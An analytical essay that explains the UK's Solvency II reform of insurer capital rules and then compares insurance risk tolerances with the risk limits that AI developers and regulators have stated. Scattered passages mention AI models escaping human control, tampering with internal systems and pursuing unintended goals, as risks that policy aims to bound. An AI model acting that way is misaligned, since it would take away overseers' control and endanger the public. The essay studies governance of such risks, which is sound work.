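$$\mathrm{RM} = c\sum_{t\ge 0}\frac{\mathrm{SCR}_t\,\max(0.9^t,\,0.25)}{(1+r)^{t+1}}$$

Here $c$ is the yearly cost of capital, $\mathrm{SCR}_t$ is the capital the insurer will have to hold against the policies in year $t$, and $r$ is the interest rate. The Treasury lowered $c$ from 6% to 4% and added the 0.9 factor, which gives less weight to capital needed in later years, though never less than a quarter of its full weight.

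Suppose an insurer's pensions need £30 million of capital in the first year and steadily less until the last payment forty years later. At an interest rate of 4%, the old formula gives a risk margin of about £23 million and the new one gives about £8 million, which is 66% less. For most non-life policies, only $c$ changes, which cuts the margin by a third.

The old margin was also very sensitive to interest rates. At an interest rate of 1%, the same pensions would have needed £32 million. HM Treasury's *Review of Solvency II*, which set out the government's decisions in November 2022, reported that almost everyone who responded to its consultation considered the margin far larger than necessary.

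### Counting future returns as capital

The matching adjustment lets an insurer count part of the income it expects from its investments as capital today. To qualify, it must hold investments whose payments closely match the pensions it owes. Woods supported the principle because an insurer with matching investments doesn't have to sell them in a bad market to pay pensioners.

He objected to how much future income insurers could count. In his example, two bonds have the same credit rating and maturity, but one pays 2% a year and the other 5%. A risk-free investment pays 1%, and the rules deduct 0.5% a year for possible losses on either bond. The insurer can therefore count 0.5% a year from the first bond as risk-free profit, and 3.5% from the second.

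The insurer adds that percentage to the interest rate it uses to value its pensions, so a higher adjustment makes the pensions look cheaper. Suppose it has received £90.5 million for promising to pay £100 million in ten years.

| Bond the insurer buys | Rate used to value the pensions | Value of the pensions (£ million) | Own funds (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2% | 1.5% | 86.2 | 4.4 |
| Pays 5% | 4.5% | 64.4 | 26.1 |

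The insurer gains almost £22 million of capital on the first day by choosing the bond with the higher interest rate. But investors may be demanding 5% on that bond because they think it is riskier than its rating suggests. If the right deduction were 2% a year, the insurer would have about £16 million of capital, £10 million less than it reported.

Woods put the benefit of the matching adjustment at about £80 billion, while life insurers' total capital was about £112 billion. He thought the deduction for losses, called the fundamental spread, relied too heavily on past defaults by companies and governments. Insurers were moving into other assets, such as property loans, that might behave differently. For more than a fifth of their BBB investments, the adjustment exceeded a reasonable estimate of the capital needed to cover a 1-in-200 loss, so an insurer could gain capital by taking more risk.

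Woods said that people who thought the 1-in-200 requirement already dealt with this problem were confusing the capital an insurer needs with the capital it has. An insurer required to hold £20 million would appear to pass with the £26 million in the table, although it really had only £16 million.

### Why the government rejected the PRA's proposal

The PRA wanted the deduction to allow for uncertainty about future losses, using the extra interest investors were demanding. Insurers answered that the existing deduction was already about 2.5 times the average rate of past defaults. They argued that market prices also reflect investors' moods, which matter little to an insurer that will hold a bond until it matures. They said a deduction based on those prices would make their reported capital less stable, raise the price of pensions and discourage investment in infrastructure.

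Market moods are a good reason not to follow prices from day to day, but they don't explain why two bonds with the same rating and maturity would pay different rates for years, one 2% and the other 5%. Respondents who addressed that question generally saw some cause for concern. By then, Woods had offered a revised version that the PRA estimated would be about 70% less volatile than its first.

In November 2022 the government chose to cut the risk margin but leave the deduction unchanged, except for finer distinctions between credit ratings. It also chose to let insurers apply the adjustment to more kinds of investment. *Solvency UK*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, attributed the decisions to "significant pushback and lobbying from insurers".

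The government accepted more risk mainly to promote economic growth. The Commission had similarly given competitiveness as one of its reasons in 2007. Insurers had promised to invest £100 billion in the British economy over ten years. In the Treasury Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Woods called the figure achievable but said enforcing the promise was the government's job. His colleague Charlotte Gerken pointed out that insurers could gain about twice as much from the matching adjustment on loans against pensioners' homes as on infrastructure.

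### A number for Parliament

At a hearing on 16 January 2023, MPs asked how much riskier insurers would become. Woods thought it "unwise to try to put a precise number on it" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said any choice about how much risk to protect against was subjective. But he agreed to try to provide a figure, and replied on 22 February (Bailey, *Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England*, 2023).

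*Government not as worried about increased risk of insurer collapse* (Simons, 2023) reports that the reform would reduce life insurers' risk margins from £22 billion in June 2022 to about £8 billion, releasing £14 billion, or 14% of the insurers' own funds, by 2032. Bailey estimated that this would raise the yearly probability of failure by about 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.6% for an insurer that only just met the requirement. Under the PRA's preferred package, the increase would have been less than half as large.

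Woods explained the method in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 7 March. His staff made one estimate with an options-pricing model and another from credit ratings, then averaged them. He said the result could only be "very broadly estimated", and he considered the matching adjustment a bigger problem than the move from 99.5% to 99.4%.

The PRA's package would also have released less than half as much capital as the government's. On these figures, both packages gave up roughly the same amount of safety for each pound of capital released. The stronger argument for the PRA's version was that correcting the matching adjustment would make insurers' reported capital more reliable.

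MPs still didn't know how much policyholders would lose in a failure. Bailey said the losses would be hard to predict and might not be limited to one insurer, Jones reported for Reuters. If every pension insurer held the minimum capital and each failure cost its policyholders 10%, as at Conservatrix, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk on £380 billion of pensions would cost policyholders an average of £38 million a year. If capital costs 4% a year, releasing £14 billion would save £560 million a year. Under the cost formula used earlier, the reform would be worthwhile unless £1 of unpaid pension was as bad as about £15 of ordinary cost. Politicians can make that judgment, but nobody asked them to make it in those terms.

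### "Up 20%" and "up 0.1 points"

The Bank also estimated a smaller increase, probably 0.03 percentage points, according to Intelligent Insurer's *UK regulator turns compliant, can work with insurer solvency plan* (2023). This estimate accounts for the temporary relief, lasting until 2032, that insurers received on older policies when Solvency II began. The relief had offset part of the risk margin, so a smaller margin also meant less relief, and insurers would gain less capital at first.

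| Way of describing the change | Estimate for 2032 | Estimate including temporary relief |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure, previously 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.53% |
| Yearly odds, previously 1 in 200 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 189 |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Relative increase | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of failure over 40 years, previously 18.2% | 21.4% | 19.1% |

The last row assumes the yearly chance stays the same for forty years, so its final column overstates how long the smaller estimate would last.

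Jones began his report with the 20% increase in the probability of insolvency, which made the reform sound dangerous. *City A.M.*, a London business newspaper, quoted the same increase as a move from 0.5% to 0.6% in *Sniffy frustrations at Solvency II reforms betray Bank's out-of-touch approach*, and complained that the PRA would have halved the capital released "for minimal risk". Woods gave MPs both figures and told them that how they felt about the change "probably depends on your perspective".

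The relative figure is useful for comparing the reform with other ways of changing an insurer's risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. A rise from 0.0005% to 0.0006% would also be a 20% increase. The change in percentage points avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how the risk builds up over the life of a pension. For a saver with forty years to go, the difference is about three percentage points if her insurer stays at the minimum.

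### What became law

The new risk margin took effect on 31 December 2023. By then higher interest rates had shrunk the old margin, so the Treasury expected the change to release £9.2 billion, rather than the £14 billion in Bailey's letter. The regulations were made under a procedure by which they become law unless Parliament objects.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) (Risk Margin)* (2023) told Parliament that the reforms "should not materially impact the level of policyholder protection", because insurers would still have to withstand a 1-in-200-year shock. The memorandum omitted the 0.6% estimate, which the Treasury included in the impact assessment it published alongside.

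The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer, rated the assessment "not fit for purpose" on the day ministers made the regulations. In *Solvency II Reform* (2023), it objected to the estimate that businesses would save £395 million a year. The Treasury had taken many of its figures from a KPMG study commissioned by the insurers' trade association, and neither the assessment nor the study explained how KPMG had calculated them. The committee did not object to the rough estimate of added failure risk that Parliament also had.

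The PRA put the rest of the package into effect during 2024. To offset some of the risk, the new rules require a senior manager at each insurer to confirm that its deduction for losses is large enough, and they let the insurer choose a larger one. The PRA can also publish each insurer's stress test results. The government promised to review the deduction after five years.

### What has happened since

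In 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority ran its first stress test under the new rules, on eleven insurers with more than 90% of the market's pension obligations. In the test, a market crisis of roughly 1-in-100 severity cut their combined capital from 185% of the requirement to 154%, and all eleven still met their requirements (*Life Insurance Stress Test*, 2025).

This is good evidence that the largest insurers can survive that scenario, but it can't show whether 0.6% was right. The test was milder than a 1-in-200 event, and the insurers started with far more than the minimum. Even if all eleven held only the minimum, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual risk would cause about one additional failure every ninety years.

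The test also measured capital using the matching adjustment. In its first stage, investors demanded more interest on risky bonds, which largely offset the harm from falling interest rates. Woods had warned about this feature in 2022, because investors who sell bonds may have good reason to expect more defaults. Later stages included defaults and downgrades, which reduced the insurers' capital. *PRA's LIST 2025 reinforces Fitch's view* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that the rating agency Fitch accepted that the sector was well capitalised, but warned that trouble could spread between companies more in a real crisis than the test assumed.

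The PRA has since turned to funded reinsurance, in which an insurer pays a reinsurer to take on both the pensions and the investment risk. If the reinsurer fails, the insurer has to take the pensions back, perhaps during a crisis. Rothesay, a British pension insurer, expects insurers to hold more capital in the United Kingdom if the PRA's proposals become policy. Employers continue to transfer pensions, moving £10.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Professional Pensions' *Pension risk transfer volumes surpass £10bn in H1* (2026).

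### The EU's revision

The EU has also loosened parts of Solvency II. Its revision, Directive (EU) 2025/2, applies from 30 January 2027. It keeps the 99.5% target but lowers the cost of capital in the risk margin from 6% to 4.75%, which on its own cuts the margin by about a fifth. The new rules also reduce the capital that insurers need for securitised assets (bundles of loans sold to investors). Kehnscherper, Schwartzkopff and Duarte (2026) report in *Private Capital Giants Target €80 Billion From EU's Insurance Regulatory Revamp* that investment firms hope to attract up to €80 billion of insurers' money as a result.

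Growth was part of the EU's motive, as it was in Britain. Skadden's *Solvency II and Solvency UK* (2025) lists insurers' role in financing the EU's economic objectives among the themes of the detailed rules. Woods expected the EU's changes to release much less capital than Britain's, relative to market size, though he was comparing early proposals. The EU was also tightening its rules in another area, which affected obligations in euros.

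Unlike a lower risk margin, a lower charge for an asset reduces the SCR itself. This brings the requirement closer to a true 1-in-200 loss if the old charge was too high, but makes insurers at the minimum more likely to fail if the old charge was right. If lower charges cut the house insurer's SCR by 5% while its risks stayed the same, its yearly chance of ruin would rise from 0.5% to 0.72% with normal losses, or to 0.55% with heavy-tailed ones. The target stated in the directive would still be 99.5%.

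### Whether the tolerance changed

The British government could truthfully say that it had kept the 1-in-200 standard. The SCR is the capital an insurer must hold above its technical provisions to cover a 1-in-200 loss, and the reform reduced those provisions. The pension insurer in the earlier example could pay out £15 million to its owners and still report the same SCR, set at the same 0.5% probability.

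An insurer's policyholders may be less safe than the standard requires, depending on what another insurer would charge to take over their pensions. If other insurers would accept the new, smaller margin, then an insurer with the minimum capital had a yearly chance of failure below 1 in 200 before the reform, and now meets the standard exactly. If other insurers would still want the old margin, an insurer with the minimum has too little capital. With a shortfall of 14%, the share of own funds in Bailey's letter, its yearly chance of being unable to pay another insurer to take over the pensions would be about 1.3% if losses are normally distributed, or 0.68% if they are heavy-tailed.

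Actual sales can't easily settle the matter, because the price a buyer wants depends partly on the capital rules it has to follow. Several respondents made this point to the Treasury.

In both cases, an insurer holding only the minimum capital has less money to back its promises than before. A government can justify this without tolerating more risk if the old requirement was based on an overestimate. Part of the British reform was such a correction, since the PRA agreed that the old margin was too large. But the government also left the matching adjustment largely unchanged to encourage investment, after its own regulator had warned that the adjustment overstated insurers' capital. Woods told MPs in September 2023 that the changes "by design, introduce a bit more risk into the system". The United Kingdom raised its tolerance for insurer failure by an amount that the Bank could estimate only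 roughly.

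## The risk limits AI developers and regulators have stated

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published conditions for holding back a dangerous model, but none of them has stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. The European Union and California, which regulate these companies, haven't stated one either. The few numbers available come from researchers and from older industries such as nuclear power. In insurance, by contrast, lawmakers had already adopted a 0.5% probability of insolvency when the British government relaxed its rules, so MPs could ask how far the change would move insurers from that number.

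At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 AI companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the agreement let companies define these thresholds by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or in other ways. The leading developers defined theirs by what a model can do.

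### What the developers promise

Anthropic used to promise a fixed standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

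Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its stated reason, in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

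Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This test has no upper limit, since a large enough expected benefit could justify a large risk. The reports describe the level of risk in words. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic also raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). From those words alone, a reader can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

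OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, says the company won't deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic on an online forum objected, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. Google treats the risk from any model below its capability thresholds as acceptable. Above the thresholds for misuse, its safeguards must reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". To judge whether they do, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar incidents have happened. Google concedes that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

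### How a capability threshold stands in for a limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for such a model include precautions against theft and filters that block dangerous answers.

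Developers base their limits on capabilities because those are what they can test. A company can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but it can't observe how often terrorists would succeed with the model's help. The same capability can, however, carry very different risks. Suppose a model has crossed the weapons threshold and ten groups a year try to use it for an attack. The safeguards fail against 1% of them, and a group that gets the model's help has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.5%. If 100 groups try, with the same model and safeguards, it is about 4.9%.

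Koessler and colleagues propose that developers reverse this calculation by first choosing a limit on risk, then modelling the routes to harm and using the results to decide which capabilities call for which safeguards. If the limit were 0.1% a year and ten groups were trying to cause harm, the safeguards could have at most a 0.2% chance of failing against each group. In 2024 they found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too lax, or too strict if, for instance, no terrorist group has access to the model.

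Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April, still lists as unsolved how to define acceptance criteria that have a meaningful connection to harm. The review argues that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack, so developers struggle to justify a particular set of safeguards. It also finds that developers judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how they would judge the total. A company that accepted each of five independent risks of 0.1% a year might reject the combined risk of about 0.5% if it calculated it.

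Some capability thresholds contain numbers. For example, one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress. That number measures the speed of progress rather than the chance of harm.

### Risk compared with what

Developers also use marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. If the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1% without the model and 1.2% with it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that exist without AI, as long as developers express it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

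The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves, the total risk can grow without any single model appearing to add much. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and each new model raises it by a tenth of its previous level. After 20 models, the yearly risk is about 0.67%, almost seven times as high.

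Limits that depend on competitors' models are the most troublesome. Google reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This reasoning is sometimes right, because withholding a model does little good when anyone can download an equivalent. But two companies can each justify a risky release by pointing to the other. Koessler and colleagues warn of a version in which every company behaves recklessly because it expects the others to. An insurer, by contrast, can't lower its capital requirement by pointing out that its rivals are weaker.

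Anthropic restricts its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The Trust can also request outside reviews. Anthropic has also promised to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has promised the same if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. For one of its weapons thresholds, it suggests a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

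### The December 2025 assessment

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) made the most detailed comparison of these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

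No company scored as high as 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The scores depended on whether a company described the harm it would not accept, gave a probability for that harm, and explained how it had chosen its limit.

| Company | Score for defining a tolerance | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams |
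| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| xAI | 13% | A misuse limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but none for loss of control |
| The other nine, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Below 10% | Mostly general wording, such as Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm" |

Most companies earned some credit for describing harms in words. None combined a probability with a severity, and the best score on that criterion was 10%. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about its risk tolerance and on justifying departures from industry norms.

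These scores measure what the companies wrote down. A company with a low score hasn't told the public how much risk it accepts, but it may still be more careful than one with a high score. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while another assessment, which considered more than written commitments, put Google DeepMind well ahead. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, but the new ones don't give a probability either.

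A limit on severity alone leaves the tolerable probability undefined. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals for Congress. Under the draft, the government would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator applying that rule would still have to decide whether a model "threatens" more than 50 deaths if the chance is 10%, or if it is 1 in 10,000.

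### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks in proportion to their severity and probability. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to set criteria for accepting a risk and apply those criteria before going ahead. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and reassess it, or halt the release or withdraw the model.

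The code requires a safety margin too. Ziosi and colleagues describe three things it should allow for:

- the risk may change, for example because users find ways to make the model more capable after its assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them or turns them off

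The code doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be, and Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out altogether. The code also doesn't require a numerical estimate of risk. A developer may express its estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" with "high" impact. The developer then compares this estimate with a limit it chose itself. Solvency II would work in a similar way if each insurer chose its own confidence level and could describe its probability of insolvency as "low" instead of giving a number.

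California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also discourage precision, because a developer that promised only "acceptable" risk would be much harder to fine than one that promised a limit the state could test, such as a yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000.

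### Numbers that others have proposed

Koessler and colleagues recommend numerical limits but don't propose any, whereas Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest several in *Affirmative safety*. They propose that regulators set a limit for each type of risk and require every developer to show that it stays below that limit. Their examples include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, for major cyberattacks and for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They justify the stricter figure for biological weapons by the extreme danger to the public, and describe all the limits as illustrations.

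Wasil and colleagues don't give a time period for these figures, and the combined risk depends heavily on it. Suppose ten developers each run the full 1 in 100,000 risk of loss of control that the limit allows. If the limit applies to a developer for a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.5% over fifty years. If it applies to each new model and every developer releases five models a year, the combined risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 2.5% over fifty years.

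The total risk allowed also depends on how many categories have their own limit. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. A single limit of 30 in a million would have made the standard three times as strict.

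Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked for a much lower figure. He wants developers to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, a level he has compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

Both limits are far below what some developers have said the risk might be. Wasil and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was 10–25%. He was estimating the total risk from everyone's AI rather than stating a level he was willing to accept, but even the lower figure is 10,000 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for one developer.

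### What the nuclear and aviation limits count

People who propose limits for AI often cite nuclear power and aviation. The limits in those industries count different events over different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Limit | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 | A member of the public dies because of the plant | One year of a plant's operation |
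| UK nuclear: broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | The same | The same |
| US nuclear: below 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the reactor's core, whether or not anyone dies | One year |
| US aviation: no more than 1 in 1 billion | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | One hour of flight |

If a plant's risk lies between the two British figures, its operator must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. The higher figure, 1 in 10,000, is therefore the most that regulators will tolerate, and the duty to reduce risk still applies to a plant that only just meets it.

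The aviation figure looks by far the strictest, mainly because an hour is so short. If a country's airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a chance of 1 in 1 billion per hour means about a 5% chance of such a failure somewhere in the fleet each year. Whether that is comparable to a limit for AI depends on which unit of AI use replaces the flight hour. An AI developer could meet a limit of 1 in 1 billion per conversation and still expect an average of one catastrophe a year if its users had a billion conversations a year.

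The British nuclear figures are hard to apply to AI for a different reason. They limit each individual's risk of death, regardless of how many others would die in the same accident. If the yearly chance of human extinction were 1 in 1 million, each person's risk would be right at the "broadly acceptable" level, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Extinction would also be a single event from which nobody could recover.

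Many regulators therefore have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but they agree much less about these. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 1 million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so they don't provide a ready-made limit for a catastrophe that might kill millions.

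Most regulators did not calculate their limits. Koessler and colleagues found that they had generally copied them from other industries or countries, which may explain why a limit of 1 in 1 million on an individual's yearly risk of death is so common. Some looked at risks that people already take, such as driving. Shipping regulators were a rare exception and calculated how much benefit should outweigh one death. But they took the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by companies' revenue, a measure that would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

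The idea of using everyday risks to set limits goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount that he recommended an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, based on the risks of routine living. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. This matches Russell's figure, though Starr's referred to the chance that one person dies.

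People's behaviour is weak evidence of how much AI risk they would accept, because drivers choose their own risk and benefit from the journey, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI. Regulators could ask the public directly, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that would include the people affected. The insurance experiments suggest treating the answers with caution. When people were offered policies with small default risks, the prices they gave implied a best probability of ruin anywhere from 1 in 210 to 1 in 960, depending on the question and on whether the researchers used the median or the average.

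### Whether developers should have a number

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues, who support limits, accept this. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why models fail, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. AI catastrophes have no record comparable to that of share prices, and even there, 36 years of data left the 1-in-200 fall anywhere between about 27% and 52%.

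Disagreement among experts matters most when their estimates fall on both sides of the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. If estimates for one model run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, it exceeds the limit whichever expert is right. If estimates for a second model run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, someone has to decide how to treat the disagreement before the limit can be applied. Wasil and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to wait for better evidence on the second model. Koessler and colleagues prefer to use the limit as one consideration among several for now. Exceeding it might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This approach is easier to defend while estimates are poor, but a company that wants to release a model can usually find other considerations to justify doing so.

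Companies could also game the estimates. A developer that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to estimate low, and the uncertainty is large enough that it can do so without obviously lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give separate assessors different steps in an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them controls the total. Splitting the steps works only if the assessors don't all err in the same direction. If five assessors each halve the probability of their own step, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

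Companies can game capability thresholds too, by testing a model half-heartedly or reinterpreting words such as "significantly". A numerical limit at least prevents a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result.

Another worry is that a number would reassure people more than it should. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The insurance case gives this some support, because the British government reassured Parliament by pointing to a 1-in-200 standard that its reform had left unchanged on paper. But a phrase like "very low" can also reassure people falsely, and it is harder to check. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and that an explicit limit makes it easier to notice when the company relaxes its standards. The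 British case also supports this argument, because MPs had a number to start from when they asked the Bank of England for a new one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He is right, but that isn't a reason to avoid a limit. An insurer's chance of ruin also depends on its managers' choices, and the 0.5% standard is meant to influence those choices.

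Risk limits are also hard to set for general-purpose models because developers can't foresee everything people will do with them and aren't responsible for all of it. Koessler and colleagues say regulators would have to specify which harms count. They suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm, especially when there is no other company that built the product involved and could be held accountable. This limit would exclude gradual harms such as job losses, which would need other rules.

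Even people who want a numerical limit disagree about who should set it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice but encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, object to developers setting the limits at all. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, and elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept. The objection is strong because developers profit from a loose limit, while people who never use their products share the danger. It applies equally to current practice, since each developer now decides for itself what "acceptable" means.

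## Setting a limit for AI catastrophe by the solvency method

A regulator could set a limit for AI catastrophe by following the same steps as a solvency standard: define the failure, choose a period and a probability, require safeguards and check the results. The definitions could be adapted to AI. The EU chose its probability using credit ratings and the capital insurers already held, and AI has no equivalent of either, so a regulator would have to choose the probability another way. Financial safeguards work only for catastrophes that leave survivors to compensate.

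### The event and the period

An insurer can fail the solvency test long before it misses a payment, so regulators get an early warning. AI regulators would get no such warning from a limit that counted only deaths. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) defines a wider category, the "Critical AI Occurrence", for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid). Under this definition, a model that escaped its developer's control for a day might count as a failure even if nobody got hurt.

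Severity needs more care than it does in insurance. A single limit on the probability of more than 1,000 deaths would treat 1,100 deaths and human extinction alike, just as VaR treats Insurers A and B alike. TVaR would have a different problem, because its average would depend almost entirely on the value assigned to extinction. Separate limits would be clearer, for example one for more than 1,000 deaths, a much lower one for more than a million, and the lowest for extinction.

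A one-year solvency standard protects a forty-year pension because another insurer can take over the policies at the end of a bad year. Nobody can take over after extinction, so a yearly limit on extinction risk should be judged only by the total risk it allows over time. To keep the total below 1% over a century, the yearly risk can be at most about 0.01%.

A constant yearly limit suits a danger that recurs, such as terrorists misusing a model. It fits less well if most of the danger falls in the decade when developers first build AI that is far more capable than people. The same 1% total would then allow 0.1% a year for ten years and almost nothing afterwards. But developers could call every decade exceptional, so a regulator that allowed this temporary limit would have to fix its end date in advance.

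### From one developer to the whole world

A policyholder depends on one insurer, so the limit set for each insurer is roughly the risk she faces. But everyone is exposed to every AI developer, so the risks from different developers add up. The table shows the total if each developer uses its full limit and their catastrophes are independent. The figure of twelve developers is the number of companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored.

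| Developers | Yearly limit for each | Total for one year | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Copying the insurance figure would therefore make a catastrophe very likely within a century. If the total risk over the century is to stay at 1%, each of five developers could have a yearly risk of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. A developer that released four models a year would have to keep the risk from each model to about 1 in 200,000.

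Developers that use similar methods may share the same flaws, so their risks probably aren't independent. Linked risks are a problem for insurers because many companies can fail at once, but they lower the total probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once. If all five developers would fail in the same years, the yearly total would be 0.5% instead of 2.5%. A regulator that doesn't know how the risks are linked can add up the individual limits, because the true total can't be higher than their sum.

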